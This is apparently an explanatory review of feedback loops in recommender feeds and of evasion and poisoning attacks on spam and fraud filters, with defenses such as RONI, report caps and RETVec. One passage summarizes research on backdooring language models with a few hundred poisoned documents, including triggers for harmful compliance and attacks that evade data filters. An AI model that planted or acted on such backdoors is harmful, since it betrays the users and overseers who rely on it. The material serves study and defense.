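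For each user, four bots watched the same 60 videos from the user's history, which gave YouTube the same information about all of them. One bot then watched the user's next 60 videos. The other three followed recommendations instead. One chose the top video in the sidebar, one chose a random sidebar video, and one chose a random homepage video. On average, these three watched less partisan videos than the bot that copied the user. The gap was small for centrist users and largest for the heaviest viewers of far-right videos, and it did not grow or shrink over the 60 videos.

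In another experiment, bots with a far-right history switched to copying a centrist. Within about 30 videos, their sidebar recommendations looked like a centrist's, even when that history was long. The homepage adjusted more slowly, and after 90 videos it still showed a few far-right ones.

Hosseinmardi and colleagues conclude that people's viewing mostly reflects their own preferences. But they measured preference by what each person watched, and YouTube may have been recommending videos to that person for years. If those recommendations had changed the person's tastes, they would have counted the change as preference. The bots also went through several months of viewing in two or three days. The results apply only to the period after YouTube changed its algorithm in 2019 to reduce viewing of what it called borderline content.

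Other audits of YouTube's recommendations have produced conflicting results. *A survey on the impacts of recommender systems* (2024) describes one that found a filter bubble, especially for right-leaning users, and another, covering 800 political channels, that found the system favored mainstream media. For *Systematic partisan content skews in TikTok during the 2024 US elections* (2026), Ibrahim, Jang and colleagues ran 323 experiments with fake accounts and collected more than 280,000 recommendations over 27 weeks. Accounts that started with Republican content saw a different mix of partisan videos from those that started with Democratic content, and the skew was not symmetrical. Such audits show what a system recommends to an account that behaves in a certain way, but because they use bots, they can't show whether the recommendations change people's opinions.

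*Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects* (Liu, Hu and colleagues, 2025) tested the effect on people in four experiments with 8,883 Americans. The researchers built a site that looked like YouTube, with real videos about gun control or the minimum wage. In three of the experiments, people watched a starting video and then chose up to four more, each time from four suggestions. The researchers randomly gave them either balanced suggestions, with two from each side of the issue, or slanted ones, with three on the same side as the video they had just watched.

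The slanted suggestions raised the share of liberal videos that liberals watched by 6 percentage points and lowered it among conservatives by 12 points. If people had chosen at random, the shift would have been about 12 points, so the greater supply of matching videos could explain all of it. After an average of 23 minutes on the site, opinions had hardly changed. The experiments could reliably detect shifts of 0.02 to 0.04 on a scale from 0 to 1, but most comparisons found none. The exceptions were shifts of 0.03 and 0.05 toward conservative views in two groups of one experiment. In the fourth experiment, people watched a fixed series of videos, and whether the videos became more extreme made no detectable difference to their views.

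The researchers fixed the slant and the set of videos in advance, so the site never learned from its users. The experiment gives good evidence about the immediate effect of slanted recommendations, but it would not detect a feedback loop whose effect grows a little each month.

### Switching a feed's algorithm off and on

Meta and outside academics ran the best-known feed experiments on Facebook and Instagram around the 2020 US election. *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior* (2023) describes one that moved consenting users to a feed with the newest posts first for up to three months. These users spent much less time on the platforms. They saw more political and untrustworthy content on both, and less uncivil content on Facebook. But the researchers found no detectable effect on their political attitudes or polarization.

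In a related experiment, Nyhan, Settle and colleagues (2023), in *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing*, reduced how much people saw from sources that shared their politics, again with no measurable effect on polarization. A third experiment, which Platformer's *How Facebook does (and doesn’t) shape our political views* also describes, hid all reshared posts and had no detectable effect on political attitudes.

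All three experiments removed something from the feeds of people already used to Facebook's ranking. If the ranked feed had already changed them, removing it for a few months might not undo the change. In *The political effects of X’s feed algorithm*, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) tested both adding and removing a ranked feed, which they could do because X (formerly Twitter) let users choose between ranked and chronological feeds. In the summer of 2023, they randomly assigned 4,965 American users to one or the other for seven weeks. About three-quarters had been using the ranked feed. The table gives the change, in percentage points, compared with similar users who kept their old feed.

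| Outcome | Ranked feed switched on | Ranked feed switched off |
|---|---|---|
| Used X at least as much as before | +5.2 | −1.6 |
| Shared Republican policy priorities | +4.7 | +0.9 |
| Found investigations of Donald Trump unacceptable | +5.5 | −1.0 |
| Did not view Ukraine's president positively | +7.4 | −0.8 |
| Followed a conservative account | +3.7 | +0.2 |

All the changes from switching the ranked feed on were statistically significant, and none of the changes from switching it off were. Gauthier and colleagues attribute the difference to the accounts people followed. The ranked feed promoted conservative posts, and some users began to follow conservative activists. Those who later switched to the chronological feed still followed these activists, so they kept seeing the activists' posts.

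This is the clearest field evidence of a slow loop. The loop does not depend on retraining, because past recommendations affect which accounts people follow, and those accounts shape their future feeds. The evidence is also a good reason to doubt that the experiments on Facebook and Instagram showed those feeds to be harmless.

The evidence is limited because only 1,206 people started on the chronological feed, and they may have reacted unusually since they had opted out of X's default. The data on whom they followed cover just 556 of them. Neither change of feed affected people's party identification or their dislike of the other party. The University of St.Gallen, where one of the researchers works, suggests that such identities may take much longer to shift than the several weeks the experiment lasted.

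*The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026) reports a longer experiment, covering six months around the 2024 election. A browser extension intercepted the posts that Facebook, Reddit and X sent to 9,386 desktop users. It left the feed alone for a control group and changed it in one of five ways for everyone else. One version moved up posts that showed qualities such as curiosity and compassion, and another added news from credible outlets across the political spectrum.

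Taken together, the five versions reduced dislike of the other party by about 0.03 standard deviations (a standard deviation measures how much people typically differ). On a 100-point scale, the gap between people's warmth toward their own party and toward the other one narrowed by 1.5 points. The effect is small, but the gap has grown by an average of only 0.6 points a year in recent decades. Daily use fell by 0.37 minutes on Facebook and 0.2 minutes on Reddit, and rose by 0.32 minutes on X. People also reported slightly worse experiences on the platforms.

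Stray and colleagues suspect they measured a lasting equilibrium, since users take about three months to adjust to a change in a platform. This may be true of the participants, but the people who write posts had no reason to adapt to a ranking that only a few thousand readers were using. Stray and colleagues expect the effect would be larger if a platform adopted such a ranking for everyone, partly because writers would then adapt too.

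### Engagement and what users say they want

Ranking models learn mainly from engagement, such as clicks, replies and time spent, because platforms collect so much of it. *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2023) examines whether engagement matches what people want. The researchers studied 806 Twitter users over two weeks in February 2023. They collected the first ten tweets in each user's ranked feed and the ten newest tweets from accounts the user followed, then mixed the two sets and asked the user about each tweet.

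The ranked tweets expressed more anger (by 0.47 standard deviations) and more hostility toward the other political side (by 0.24). Users liked the ranked tweets slightly better overall (by 0.06) but liked the political ones less (by 0.18). Twitter had found in its own tests that the ranked feed made people spend more time on the site, so for political tweets, the model was raising engagement while showing people tweets they said they didn't want.

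Milli and colleagues also simulated a feed of the tweets each user said they most wanted to see. It was less angry and less partisan, but mainly because it left out tweets from the other side. Hostility toward the user's opponents stayed about the same. A platform that trained on stated preferences could therefore reduce anger and still narrow what people see. However, the simulation had only about 20 tweets per user to choose from. A real platform, with more to choose from, might find civil posts from the other side that people would welcome.

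The study captured each feed at a single moment. Milli and colleagues note that a ranked feed influences whom people follow and what writers choose to post, so over time it also changes the chronological feed they used for comparison. The full effect of ranking may therefore be larger than the difference they measured.

Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2026) suggest how engagement could drive a feedback loop in *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions*. They asked 715 American users of X about their values, such as caring, tradition and security, and used a language model to label the values expressed in the posts available to them. Users' values correlated positively with those in posts from accounts they followed (0.30 on average), but negatively with the values that X's ranking promoted (−0.15). The mismatch was greater for Democrats (−0.23) than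 for Republicans (−0.04).

People mostly liked and reposted posts that fit their values. The posts they replied to fit less well, and for Democrats the correlation between replying and fit was slightly negative, probably because people often reply to argue. X has weighted a predicted reply up to 27 times as heavily as a predicted like. Replies made up only 6.8% of engagement in the study, but they would supply about two-thirds of the total score if each counted as 27 likes and every other engagement counted as one. A user who argues with posts they dislike may therefore be shown more of them and argue more.

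Epstein and colleagues call this a flywheel and acknowledge that nobody has yet tested it causally. They also have little data on individual behavior, with only 961 labeled acts of engagement from 149 people. The idea is plausible, and a platform could test it by reducing the weight on replies for a random group of users.

### Users who train their feeds

Engagement can also be a misleading signal when users know that a model is learning from them. In *Measuring Strategization in Recommendation*, Cen, Ilyas and colleagues (2024) built a music player and analyzed how 657 people used it in two five-minute sessions. The player chose songs at random, so nothing people did affected what they heard. Before the second session, the researchers told some people that the system would give more weight to likes and dislikes, told others that it would give more weight to listening time, and told the rest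 nothing.

People told about likes rated an average of 11.7 songs, compared with 6.4 for those told about listening time. The researchers also told half of all participants at the start that they would get personal recommendations at the end. This group rated 3.6 more songs than the others and quickly skipped 3.0 more, apparently to give the system more information.

Participants may simply have been following the suggestion about likes rather than planning ahead. Cen and colleagues reply that people told about listening time rated 3.0 fewer songs than those told nothing, although their instructions didn't mention ratings. But if people were planning ahead, the hint should have had a larger effect on those who expected recommendations, and the researchers found no strong evidence that it did.

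In a survey afterward, about 47% of participants described trying to steer real recommendation systems. This figure is rough, because ChatGPT classified the answers and its totals varied widely between runs. One participant gave a thumbs-up to a Blink-182 song they hated in order to hear more punk. Others avoided liking songs they enjoyed so they wouldn't get too many similar ones, or used private browsing to keep a search from affecting their recommendations.

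If such behavior is common, people give likes partly to steer the algorithm, and the meaning of a like can change when the algorithm does. A new recommender might get more likes in an A/B test because people are working harder to correct it. ChatGPT's thumbs-up button could have the same problem. Cen and colleagues did not test whether steering gets people better recommendations, and they explained their signals more clearly than most platforms do.

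### Publishers and Facebook's 2018 ranking change

Publishers have more to gain than ordinary users from learning what a ranking rewards. In January 2018, Facebook announced that its feed would favor posts that led to "meaningful social interactions", such as comments between friends. In September 2021, the Wall Street Journal described the consequences, using internal documents that former employee Frances Haugen had copied. One version of the ranking formula gave a like one point and a substantial comment 30.

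According to the Journal, Facebook's researchers warned that publishers and political parties were shifting toward outrage in their posts because it drew comments and shares. One Polish party's social media team told the company that the ranking change had led it to go from an even mix of positive and negative posts to 80% negative. Facebook replied that a ranking change was not the source of the world's divisions.

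These documents are weaker evidence than an experiment. The Polish figure is a party's own estimate, there was no comparison group, and a party has an interest in blaming the platform for its negative campaigning. Still, the documents describe a response that none of the feed experiments could have produced, because publishers write for the ranking that most of their readers use.

### The case against alarm, and loops that experiments miss

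Several of these researchers think the public is more alarmed than the evidence warrants. Hosseinmardi and colleagues call popular accounts of algorithmic manipulation overstated. They point out that when the right-wing network Parler shut down, its users found similar conspiratorial content elsewhere, which suggests that demand matters more than any one platform's recommendations. Garcia (2023), in *Influence of Facebook algorithms on political polarization tested*, took the 2020 results to suggest that changing feeds has limited power to reduce polarization.

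The short length of the experiments is also not enough reason to dismiss their null results. Liu, Hu and colleagues reviewed a decade of persuasion experiments in the journal that published their study and found that the median exposure lasted 101 seconds. Many of those experiments found strong effects, but Liu, Hu and colleagues found almost none in an experiment that lasted 23 minutes. If YouTube were radicalizing viewers on a large scale, some sign of it should probably have appeared. The researchers do not rule out effects that take years or are limited to a small, susceptible group.

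This is a strong argument against the claim that recommendations quickly change most people's politics, but a much weaker one against slow feedback loops. The experiments assign people to groups within the same live platform, so both groups normally get recommendations from the same underlying model, which keeps training on everyone's data, and choose from the same supply of posts. If five years of retraining had made everyone's feed angrier, the difference between the groups could still be zero, however long the experiment ran.

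To isolate the effect of retraining, a company would have to give separate groups of users their own copies of the model and compare the groups over many months. One copy could learn from the results of its own recommendations, as usual, while the other learned from items shown at random. Long tests are feasible, since KuaFu's engineers ran one for ten months, but a second live model would be expensive, and its users might get worse recommendations. To measure how publishers respond as well, the company would need to separate whole countries or language communities, so that publishers in each group faced only one ranking.

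## Laboratory attacks on spam filters that retrain

Spammers adapt to filters, much as publishers adapt to rankings so that more people see their posts. Researchers divide the spammers' methods into evasion and poisoning. Evasion means changing an input so that a fixed model misclassifies it. For example, a spammer selling pills might add words such as "agenda" and "minutes", which the filter associates with office mail. Poisoning means supplying training data to change what a model learns. A spammer might send junk mail full of the same office words so that the filter learns to treat them as signs of spam and blocks real mail about meetings.

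Retraining helps against evasion, because once users report disguised messages, the next version of the filter can learn to recognize them. But it also makes poisoning possible, since a filter that trains on incoming mail learns from anyone who can send an email. In *Can Machine Learning Be Secure?* (2006), Barreno, Nelson and colleagues warned that online learning may make poisoning easier and that gradual attacks may be hard to detect. They also noted that relying more on prior knowledge makes a model harder to manipulate but less able to adapt to real changes in the data.

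### Spam filtering as a game

In *Adversarial Classification* (2004), Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues modeled evasion as a game in which each side tries to maximize its score. The filter gains 1 point for each message it classifies correctly and loses 1 for each spam message it lets through. It loses 10, 100 or 1,000 points for blocking a legitimate message, depending on the test, because users mind this much more than receiving spam. The spammer gains 20 points for each message that gets through and loses 1 point for each word added or replaced, so a spammer who changed more than 20 words in a message would lose more points than it gained.

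Dalvi and colleagues attacked a naive Bayes filter, which adds up the evidence from each word in a message. A word that is ten times as common in legitimate mail as in spam lowers the message's spam score by about 2.3, the natural logarithm of 10. If a message is 6 points over the threshold, adding three such words gets it past the filter. They also built a filter adapted to this attack. When a message looks legitimate, the adapted filter works out which spam messages a spammer could have disguised as that message, and raises its estimate of the chance of spam accordingly.

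They tested both filters on 2,412 legitimate messages from a linguistics mailing list and 481 spam messages. The table shows how many spam messages got through when the penalty for blocking legitimate mail was 10 points.

| Spammer's method | Ordinary filter | Adapted filter |
|---|---|---|
| No disguise | 94 | – |
| Adding words | 481 | 93 |
| Replacing words with synonyms | 408 | 164 |

The ordinary filter missed every spam message once the spammer could add words, while the adapted filter did about as well as if there had been no attack. The adapted filter also blocked no legitimate messages in that test, while the ordinary filter blocked two. It was designed on the assumption that spammers would disguise their mail, so it could classify an undisguised but suspicious message as probably legitimate.

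This is close to a best case for the filter, which was given clean training data and the exact method the spammer would use to choose words. The spammer, in turn, knew everything about the ordinary filter. A year later, in *Adversarial Learning*, Lowd and Meek called it unrealistic to assume that a spammer knows this much, but they showed that an attacker could learn enough about simple filters to attack them by probing them.

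Dalvi and colleagues also let the spammer and the filter keep adapting to each other. The spammer added words typical of legitimate mail, and the next filter learned that those words now appeared in spam. The spammer then dropped them, so the next filter again treated them as signs of legitimate mail, and the spammer went back to using them. The filter's score alternated between two levels and never settled, because each new model learned only from the latest round, much like the navigation app that retrained on only the latest day. In every round, the adapted filter still beat an ordinary filter retrained on the previous round.

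### Poisoning SpamBayes

Barreno and colleagues classified attacks on learning systems by three properties. The first is influence. A causative attack changes the training data, while an exploratory attack only probes or fools an already trained model. The second is the kind of harm. An integrity attack gets something bad past the system, while an availability attack causes so many errors that the system becomes useless. The third is how specific the attack is, from a single message to all mail. *The security of machine learning* (Barreno, Nelson and colleagues, 2010) later expanded this scheme and illustrated it with the open-source spam filter SpamBayes.

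In 2008, Nelson, Barreno and colleagues tested causative availability attacks on SpamBayes, which then had more than 700,000 downloads, in *Exploiting Machine Learning to Subvert Your Spam Filter*. The attacker in these tests tries to make the filter block legitimate mail. A spammer might do this so that frustrated users turn the filter off, and a dishonest contractor might do it to stop a customer from receiving rival bids.

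The researchers trained SpamBayes on 10,000 emails, half of them spam, from a public collection of 92,189. They then added attack messages to the training mail, correctly labeled as spam, containing about 90,000 words common in online discussions. With 101 attack messages, about 1% of the training mail, the filter misclassified 36% of legitimate messages.

The reason so few messages did so much damage lies in how SpamBayes scores each word. Leaving out a small adjustment for rare words, the score is

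score = s / (s + h)

where s is the share of spam messages that contain the word and h is the share of legitimate messages that contain it. Suppose "agenda" appears in 50 of 5,000 legitimate messages and 5 of 5,000 spam messages. Its score is 0.001/0.011, or about 0.09, a strong sign of legitimate mail. After 101 attack messages containing the word, it appears in 106 of 5,101 spam messages and its score rises to 0.68, which counts toward spam. A word like "the", which is in most messages of both kinds, hardly changes. If it was in 4,000 legitimate messages and 3,500 spam messages, its score goes from 0.467 to 0.469.

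SpamBayes ignores words with scores near 0.5 and judges each message by up to 150 of the most telling ones. These tend to be words that appear in few messages, like "agenda", so the attacker only has to outnumber those few messages. Each attack message also changes the scores of tens of thousands of words, which makes the 1% figure somewhat misleading. Nelson and colleagues note that when attack messages made up 2% of the mail, they contained 6.4 times as many words as all the original messages combined.

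A targeted version of the attack needs far fewer words. The contractor could send junk mail containing the names of rival companies and their products. In a test on 20 target emails, an attacker who sent 300 messages and guessed 30% of the words in each target changed how the filter classified 60% of the targets.

### Two early defenses

Nelson and colleagues' first defense, Reject On Negative Impact (RONI), measures how much training on each message harms the filter. It trains a small filter with and without the message, compares the two versions' mistakes on 50 other emails, and repeats this five times with different samples. If the message causes too many mistakes, the real filter never trains on it. RONI caught every message from the broad attack and wrongly rejected none of 120 ordinary spam messages. But it failed against the targeted attack, because that attack affects an email that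 hasn't arrived yet and may do no visible harm to existing mail.

The second defense adjusts the thresholds that separate spam from legitimate mail. The broad attack raises the scores of both kinds of mail, so higher thresholds might still separate them. In a preliminary test, the filter stopped classifying legitimate mail as spam. But even when attack messages were only 1% of the total, it labeled almost all spam "unsure", which would have left users to sort it themselves.

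On the SpamBayes mailing list, Justin Mason, who created the spam filter SpamAssassin, proposed the simpler remedy of limiting how many words the filter learns from any one message (Mason, 2008, *interesting paper*). This would weaken the broad attack with almost no downside, but it probably wouldn't weaken the targeted one, which can use short messages.

### Filtering out suspicious training data

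RONI checks how a message affects the model. Another approach, data sanitization, takes less computation and removes training examples that look unusual. In *Certified Defenses for Data Poisoning Attacks*, Steinhardt, Koh and Liang (2017) calculated approximate upper limits on the damage an attacker could do despite such filtering. Two image datasets were resilient even with a simple defense, but on a set of film reviews, 3% poisoned data could raise the error rate from 12% to 23%.

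Koh, Steinhardt and Liang (2018), in *Stronger Data Poisoning Attacks Break Data Sanitization Defenses*, designed attacks to get past five kinds of filter that remove suspicious training data. With 3% poisoned data, they raised a spam classifier's error rate from 3% to 24%. One filter removed examples that were far from their nearest neighbors, so they placed poisoned examples close together to make each other look normal. The most useful filter removed examples far from their class average, which at least limited how much each remaining example could shift the model. *What Distributions are Robust to Indiscriminate Poisoning Attacks for Linear Learners?* (2023) likewise found that sanitization helps mainly by restricting the range of examples an attacker can use.

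Koh and colleagues also found that stronger regularization, a defense Barreno and colleagues had proposed in 2006, sometimes made the attack more effective. Regularization penalizes complicated models, which reduces the influence of any single example. But it also made the model less able to fit the few poisoned examples without changing its other predictions.

When a model learns from a stream, the timing of poisoned examples matters too. *Data Poisoning Attacks against Online Learning* (Wang and Chaudhuri, 2018) found that models whose learning rates fell quickly were more vulnerable. Later examples have less effect on such a model, so they may not undo early damage. The falling learning rate that keeps an ad model's estimates stable could therefore also preserve the effects of early poisoning.

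### Filters and poisoning in the age of language models

SpamBayes scores each word separately and ignores word order. A language model processes words in context, and each of its parameters affects how it handles many different words, so an attacker can't work out the effect of a message by counting words. The model has also already been trained on other text, which should make it less dependent on a few thousand local emails.

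Language models are still vulnerable to evasion. Tang and Li (2025), in *An Investigation of Large Language Models and Their Vulnerabilities in Spam Detection*, trained two small language models, GPT-2 and BERT, to filter spam, then added words to the spam that had fooled an older type of filter. On one dataset, the models missed all the spam when these words came first and 27 to 53% when they came after the first sentence. When the words came last, the models missed 1 to 5%, about the same as without an attack. But the models processed only the first 32 tokens of each email, so words at the start may have pushed the spam past that limit, and words at the end often fell beyond it. Tang and Li's "poisoning" test trained the models on one collection of messages and tested them on another, which is closer to drift than to poisoning.

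The best evidence on how much poisoned data it takes to corrupt a language model comes from outside spam filtering. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained 72 models from scratch, with 600 million to 13 billion parameters. They planted a backdoor, a hidden behavior that made the models produce gibberish only after a certain trigger phrase. About 250 poisoned documents were enough at every model size, and 100 were too few. For the largest model, those 250 documents were only 0.00016% of the training text. The researchers also fine-tuned existing models to comply with harmful requests after a trigger. Success again depended mainly on the number of poisoned examples, even when they increased the clean data from 1,000 examples to 100,000.

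More clean data does sometimes matter. *Homeopathic Learning* (2026) describes attempts to make models answer someone called Michael in German. With 100,000 clean examples, one model learned this from 500 poisoned examples but not from 400. Another model never learned it from 15,000 poisoned examples alone, so some clean data can make poisoning more effective. Souly and colleagues also found that further training on clean data slowly weakened a backdoor. Routine updates might therefore weaken the effect of old poison if the attacker doesn't keep adding more.

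A backdoor is also harder to notice than the attack on SpamBayes, because the model behaves normally until someone uses the trigger. A test like RONI would probably miss it, since the poisoned examples don't have to cause mistakes on ordinary inputs.

Recent attempts to filter poisoned text have had poor results. *The Privacy Fallacy of Crowdsourced Fine-Tuning* (2026) tested several detectors on data designed to make a model leak private training examples. Most versions of the detectors found none of the poisoned examples, and the best had an F1 score of only 0.378. *Phantom Transfer* (2026) describes an attack that can survive data filtering. The researchers tested it against defenses including a language model given a full description of the attack.

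Filters built to select high-quality text may favor poisoned text over ordinary text. *Anti-AI in the Wild* (2026) examined Poison Fountain, a project that supplies corrupted text to AI companies' web crawlers. A widely used quality filter would have kept 42.6% of this text but only 11.2% of ordinary English web pages. The corrupted text was wrong but well written, and the filter could measure only the quality of the writing.

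### What the attackers know and control

Koh and colleagues assume an attacker who knows the clean training data, the training method and the emails used to test the filter. Wang and Chaudhuri assume one who knows the whole data stream in advance. *An Investigation of Data Poisoning Defenses for Online Learning* (2019) also considers a more realistic attacker, who knows only the past and can add examples only at set times. Security researchers often assume a well-informed attacker because a defense that works only while its details stay secret is fragile. This assumption makes for a good test of a defense but a poor estimate of how often attacks would succeed.

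Surveys of the field make similar criticisms. Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues (2023), in *Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security*, asked 271 people who work with AI in industry what outsiders could access. They concluded that poisoning research often assumes that attackers control an impractically large share of the training data. Schwarzschild, Goldblum and colleagues (2020), in *Just How Toxic is Data Poisoning?*, found that the success of attacks depended heavily on test details and might not carry over to realistic settings.

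These criticisms apply less to the broad attack on SpamBayes than to most others, because the attacker needs to know only the language of the victim's mail. Its main assumption is that the filter trains on the attacker's mail. Nelson and colleagues imagined an organization that retrains its filter every week on all the mail its users receive, without anyone inspecting the messages. A filter that trained only on messages its users had corrected would be harder to poison, though they suggest that an attacker could design messages that the filter would misclassify and users would then report.

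A large training set also offers some protection. One percent of 10,000 messages is only 100, but one percent of a billion is ten million, and a large email provider would probably notice ten million messages stuffed with unrelated words. Size offers much less protection against a targeted attack. If a small company's name appears in only a few hundred of those billion messages, an attacker might need no more than a few thousand to make the filter treat the name as a sign of spam.

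Mason pointed out that researchers had published a very similar attack in 2004 and that he hadn't seen spammers use it in the four years since. Evasion may have been easier, and a spammer gets paid when a message reaches an inbox and gains little from blocking other people's mail.

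## Operators' reports from spam and fraud filtering

Mason had not yet seen spammers poison a filter in 2008, but by late 2017 Gmail faced such attempts regularly. In *Attacks against machine learning* (2018), Elie Bursztein, who researched online abuse at Google, wrote that some of the most advanced spam groups tried to mislead Gmail's filter by reporting huge numbers of spam emails as "not spam". Google saw at least four large attempts between late November 2017 and early 2018. Unlike the attacker in the SpamBayes experiments, who wanted the filter to block legitimate mail, these groups wanted it to accept their spam.

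Companies that run filters see real attacks, but they choose what to publish. Bursztein doesn't say how many false reports Gmail received or whether any of the four attempts changed what it let through.

People also use false reports against each other. In 2017, users of the forum 4chan left thousands of one-star ratings to push the CNN app down the rankings in Google's and Apple's app stores. Bursztein advises designers to assume that people will use any feedback mechanism to attack legitimate users.

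### Disguised words and Gmail's text model

Spammers also keep trying to evade filters, often by misspelling words, replacing letters with lookalikes or inserting invisible characters. A filter with a fixed vocabulary treats "invo1ce" as an unknown word. Retraining can teach it that spelling, but the spammer can easily invent another.

Google responded with RETVec, which converts each word into a list of numbers for the spam classifier. It takes up to 16 characters of the word and writes each character's standard code as 24 binary digits. A small neural network then compresses these 384 digits into 256 numbers. The network is trained on pairs of versions of the same word, most of them with random typos, to give both versions similar numbers. The classifier can then treat "invo1ce" much like "invoice" even if it has never encountered that spelling. Bursztein, Zhang and colleagues (2023) found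 in *RETVec* that classifiers using the method were up to 15% more resilient than those using other methods when a fifth of the words contained typos.

Google (2023) reported that RETVec improved Gmail's spam detection rate by 38% over the baseline, reduced false positives by 19.4% and cut the model's use of specialized chips by 83%. The 38% can't apply to Gmail's filtering as a whole, because Google says Gmail blocks more than 99.9% of spam, phishing and malware, and a detection rate above 72.5% can't rise by 38% without passing 100%. The baseline may have been one classifier among several, or the test may have used especially difficult messages. The fall in false positives is still informative, because making a filter stricter catches more spam but normally blocks more legitimate mail too.

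### Facebook's race against phishing

*Facebook Immune System* (Stein, Chen and Mangla, 2011) describes software that checked 25 billion user actions a day for signs of abuse. The paper divides the contest with attackers into four phases. During Attack, the abuse spreads unnoticed. During Detect, Facebook knows about the abuse but is still preparing a response, for example by training a model. During Defense, the response works and the attacker hasn't noticed it. During Mutate, the attacker has noticed and is looking for a way around it. Facebook tried to shorten the first two phases, when the attacker is gaining, and lengthen the last two.

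In one such contest, phishers used stolen accounts to send messages with predictable subject lines. Facebook filtered the messages by their text, so the phishers added punctuation, formatting code and images. Facebook then relied more on users' spam reports and on the internet addresses the messages came from. To get around that, the phishers needed networks of hijacked computers, which cost far more than changing a subject line.

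Speed matters because each stolen account can be used to steal others. Stein and colleagues describe an attack that began with a few accounts, grew exponentially and was sending thousands of messages an hour before Facebook detected it in the eighth hour. They would rather have a 2% false-positive rate today, while an attack affects 1,000 users, than a 1% rate tomorrow, when it affects 100,000. A few hours' delay made Meta's ad predictions only slightly worse, but the same delay does much more harm when an attack is growing exponentially.

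Facebook therefore loaded new models and rules without restarting any service, and some programs could add training data to its models every second. But it also kept measures that took longer to compute, such as a daily count of how many different people had posted each link. Attackers found these harder to work around, which lengthened the Mutate phase.

### How a card-fraud model selects its own training data

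Facebook's users can report spam within seconds, but banks usually learn about fraud much later, and which cases they learn about first depends on the model. Dal Pozzolo, Boracchi and colleagues (2017) explain this process in *Credit Card Fraud Detection*, drawing on a system their industrial partner uses every day.

Suppose someone spends €200 online by card. Automatic checks confirm that the card is active and has enough money, and fixed rules block the payment if it is clearly fraudulent. If the payment goes through, a model then estimates the probability that it was fraudulent. If this estimate is among the day's highest, an investigator calls the cardholder, and the bank can label the payment as fraudulent or genuine almost at once. Otherwise nobody checks, though the cardholder may notice the charge weeks later and dispute it. If no dispute arrives within a set period, such as a month,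 the bank records the payment as genuine. The bank normally retrains the model once a day.

Investigators can check very few payments. The larger of the paper's two datasets has about 185,000 online payments a day, about 440 of them fraudulent, and the experiments assume that investigators can check 100 cards a day. Nearly all the fresh labels therefore come from cards the model has already flagged as risky. If thieves find a kind of payment that the model scores as safe, investigators don't call the cardholders, and the bank has to wait for them to dispute the payments. Any fraud the cardholder overlooks enters the training data as a genuine payment, which trains the model to score similar payments as safe.

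A recommender can reduce this kind of bias by showing some items at random. A bank could likewise check some payments at random, but each check would replace one on a payment more likely to be fraudulent, and Dal Pozzolo and colleagues think investigators would ignore requests to make random checks. Facebook could more easily switch off a rule for a small group of users and see, for example, whether they rejected the friend requests that the rule would have blocked. A bank that did this with its blocking rules would have to let suspected thefts go ahead.

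### Separate models for fast and slow labels

Dal Pozzolo and colleagues argue against combining the two kinds of label in one training set. The investigators' labels are recent, but they are few and cover mainly suspicious payments, while the delayed labels cover all payments but may be out of date. The researchers trained one model on the last 15 days of investigators' labels and another on eight days of delayed labels, which arrived after a week. They averaged the two models' fraud probabilities to decide which cards to check.

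They tested this on more than 75 million payments from 2013 to 2015. The table shows alert precision, the share of alerts that were fraudulent payments, for both datasets. The last column gives AUC, the ranking measure used in the ad replays, for 2014–15.

| Training data | Precision, 2013 (%) | Precision, 2014–15 (%) | AUC (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two models, averaged | 75 | 77 | 94 |
| Investigators' labels only | 73 | 73 | 87 |
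| Both kinds in one model | 54 | 61 | 91 |
| Delayed labels only | 50 | 57 | 94 |
| Every true label, no delay | 58 | 63 | 96 |

The last row shows an ideal that no bank could achieve, in which the model learns the true label of every payment from the past week. This model ranked payments best overall, but its alerts were less precise than those of the two averaged models. Investigators see only the riskiest payments, and a model trained mostly on ordinary purchases trains less on distinguishing frauds from honest payments that look suspicious. The biased sample therefore helped with this task. But the tests also counted undisputed payments as genuine, so they can't show how many frauds every model missed.

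In a second test, the delayed labels took 15 days to arrive, and the researchers measured the share of checked cards that had a fraudulent transaction. On the 2014–15 data, a model that was never retrained scored 23%, and retraining daily on the delayed labels raised that to only 24%. The gain may have been small because many fraud schemes last only days and have ended by the time the labels arrive. With the same amount of data and no delay, the score was 31%, and with the two averaged models it was 38%.

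The researchers also tried to correct the bias with importance weighting, which works like the inverse-propensity weighting used in recommenders. For the model trained only on investigators' labels, precision fell from 73% to 68% on the later data and to 59% on the earlier data. The payments most likely to be selected were also the most likely to be fraudulent, so the correction reduced the influence of the most useful examples. The weighted version also used a different type of decision tree, which may account for some of the drop.

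### Standing defenses against manipulation

Bursztein recommends that no small group of users or internet addresses supply a large share of the training data. A company can cap the number of reports it uses from each person or give each further report less weight. If a spammer's 1,000 accounts each submit 1,000 false reports, a cap of ten per account reduces the million reports to 10,000, and the spammer would need 100 times as many accounts to have the same effect. Facebook also considered each reporter's reputation. These limits make poisoning more expensive, but they don't stop an attacker who can buy more accounts. Bursztein blames the wide use of such limits for a busy black market in accounts and addresses.

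Bursztein also recommends that, before a new model goes live, operators run it alongside the old model on the same traffic, compare their outputs, and check that it correctly classifies a "golden" set of known attacks and normal messages. The published accounts of Monolith and SONA don't describe release tests of this kind. But an attacker who shifted the model slightly each day might never cause a suspicious difference from the day before, and the golden set can reveal mistakes only on examples that somebody thought to include. Comparing each new model with one from several months ago would help detect gradual attacks, though normal drift would also produce differences.

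Companies also hide their responses from attackers. Bursztein advises giving people who probe a filter as little information as possible, and delaying it. Facebook hid a suspected phisher's messages from the intended victims but still showed them to the phisher, who might waste hours before noticing the block.

Fixed rules work alongside the learned models. In an example from Stein and colleagues, Facebook moves a message to the spam folder only if it contains a link, one model scores the sender above a threshold for being fake, and another scores the link above a threshold for being malicious. Gmail combines several classifiers with a system that tracks senders' reputations. An attacker who gets past one component still has to get past the others. Rules are also easier to correct than learned models. Fraud investigators can't edit the model, but they can write a rule against a new scheme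 or remove one that causes too many false alarms.

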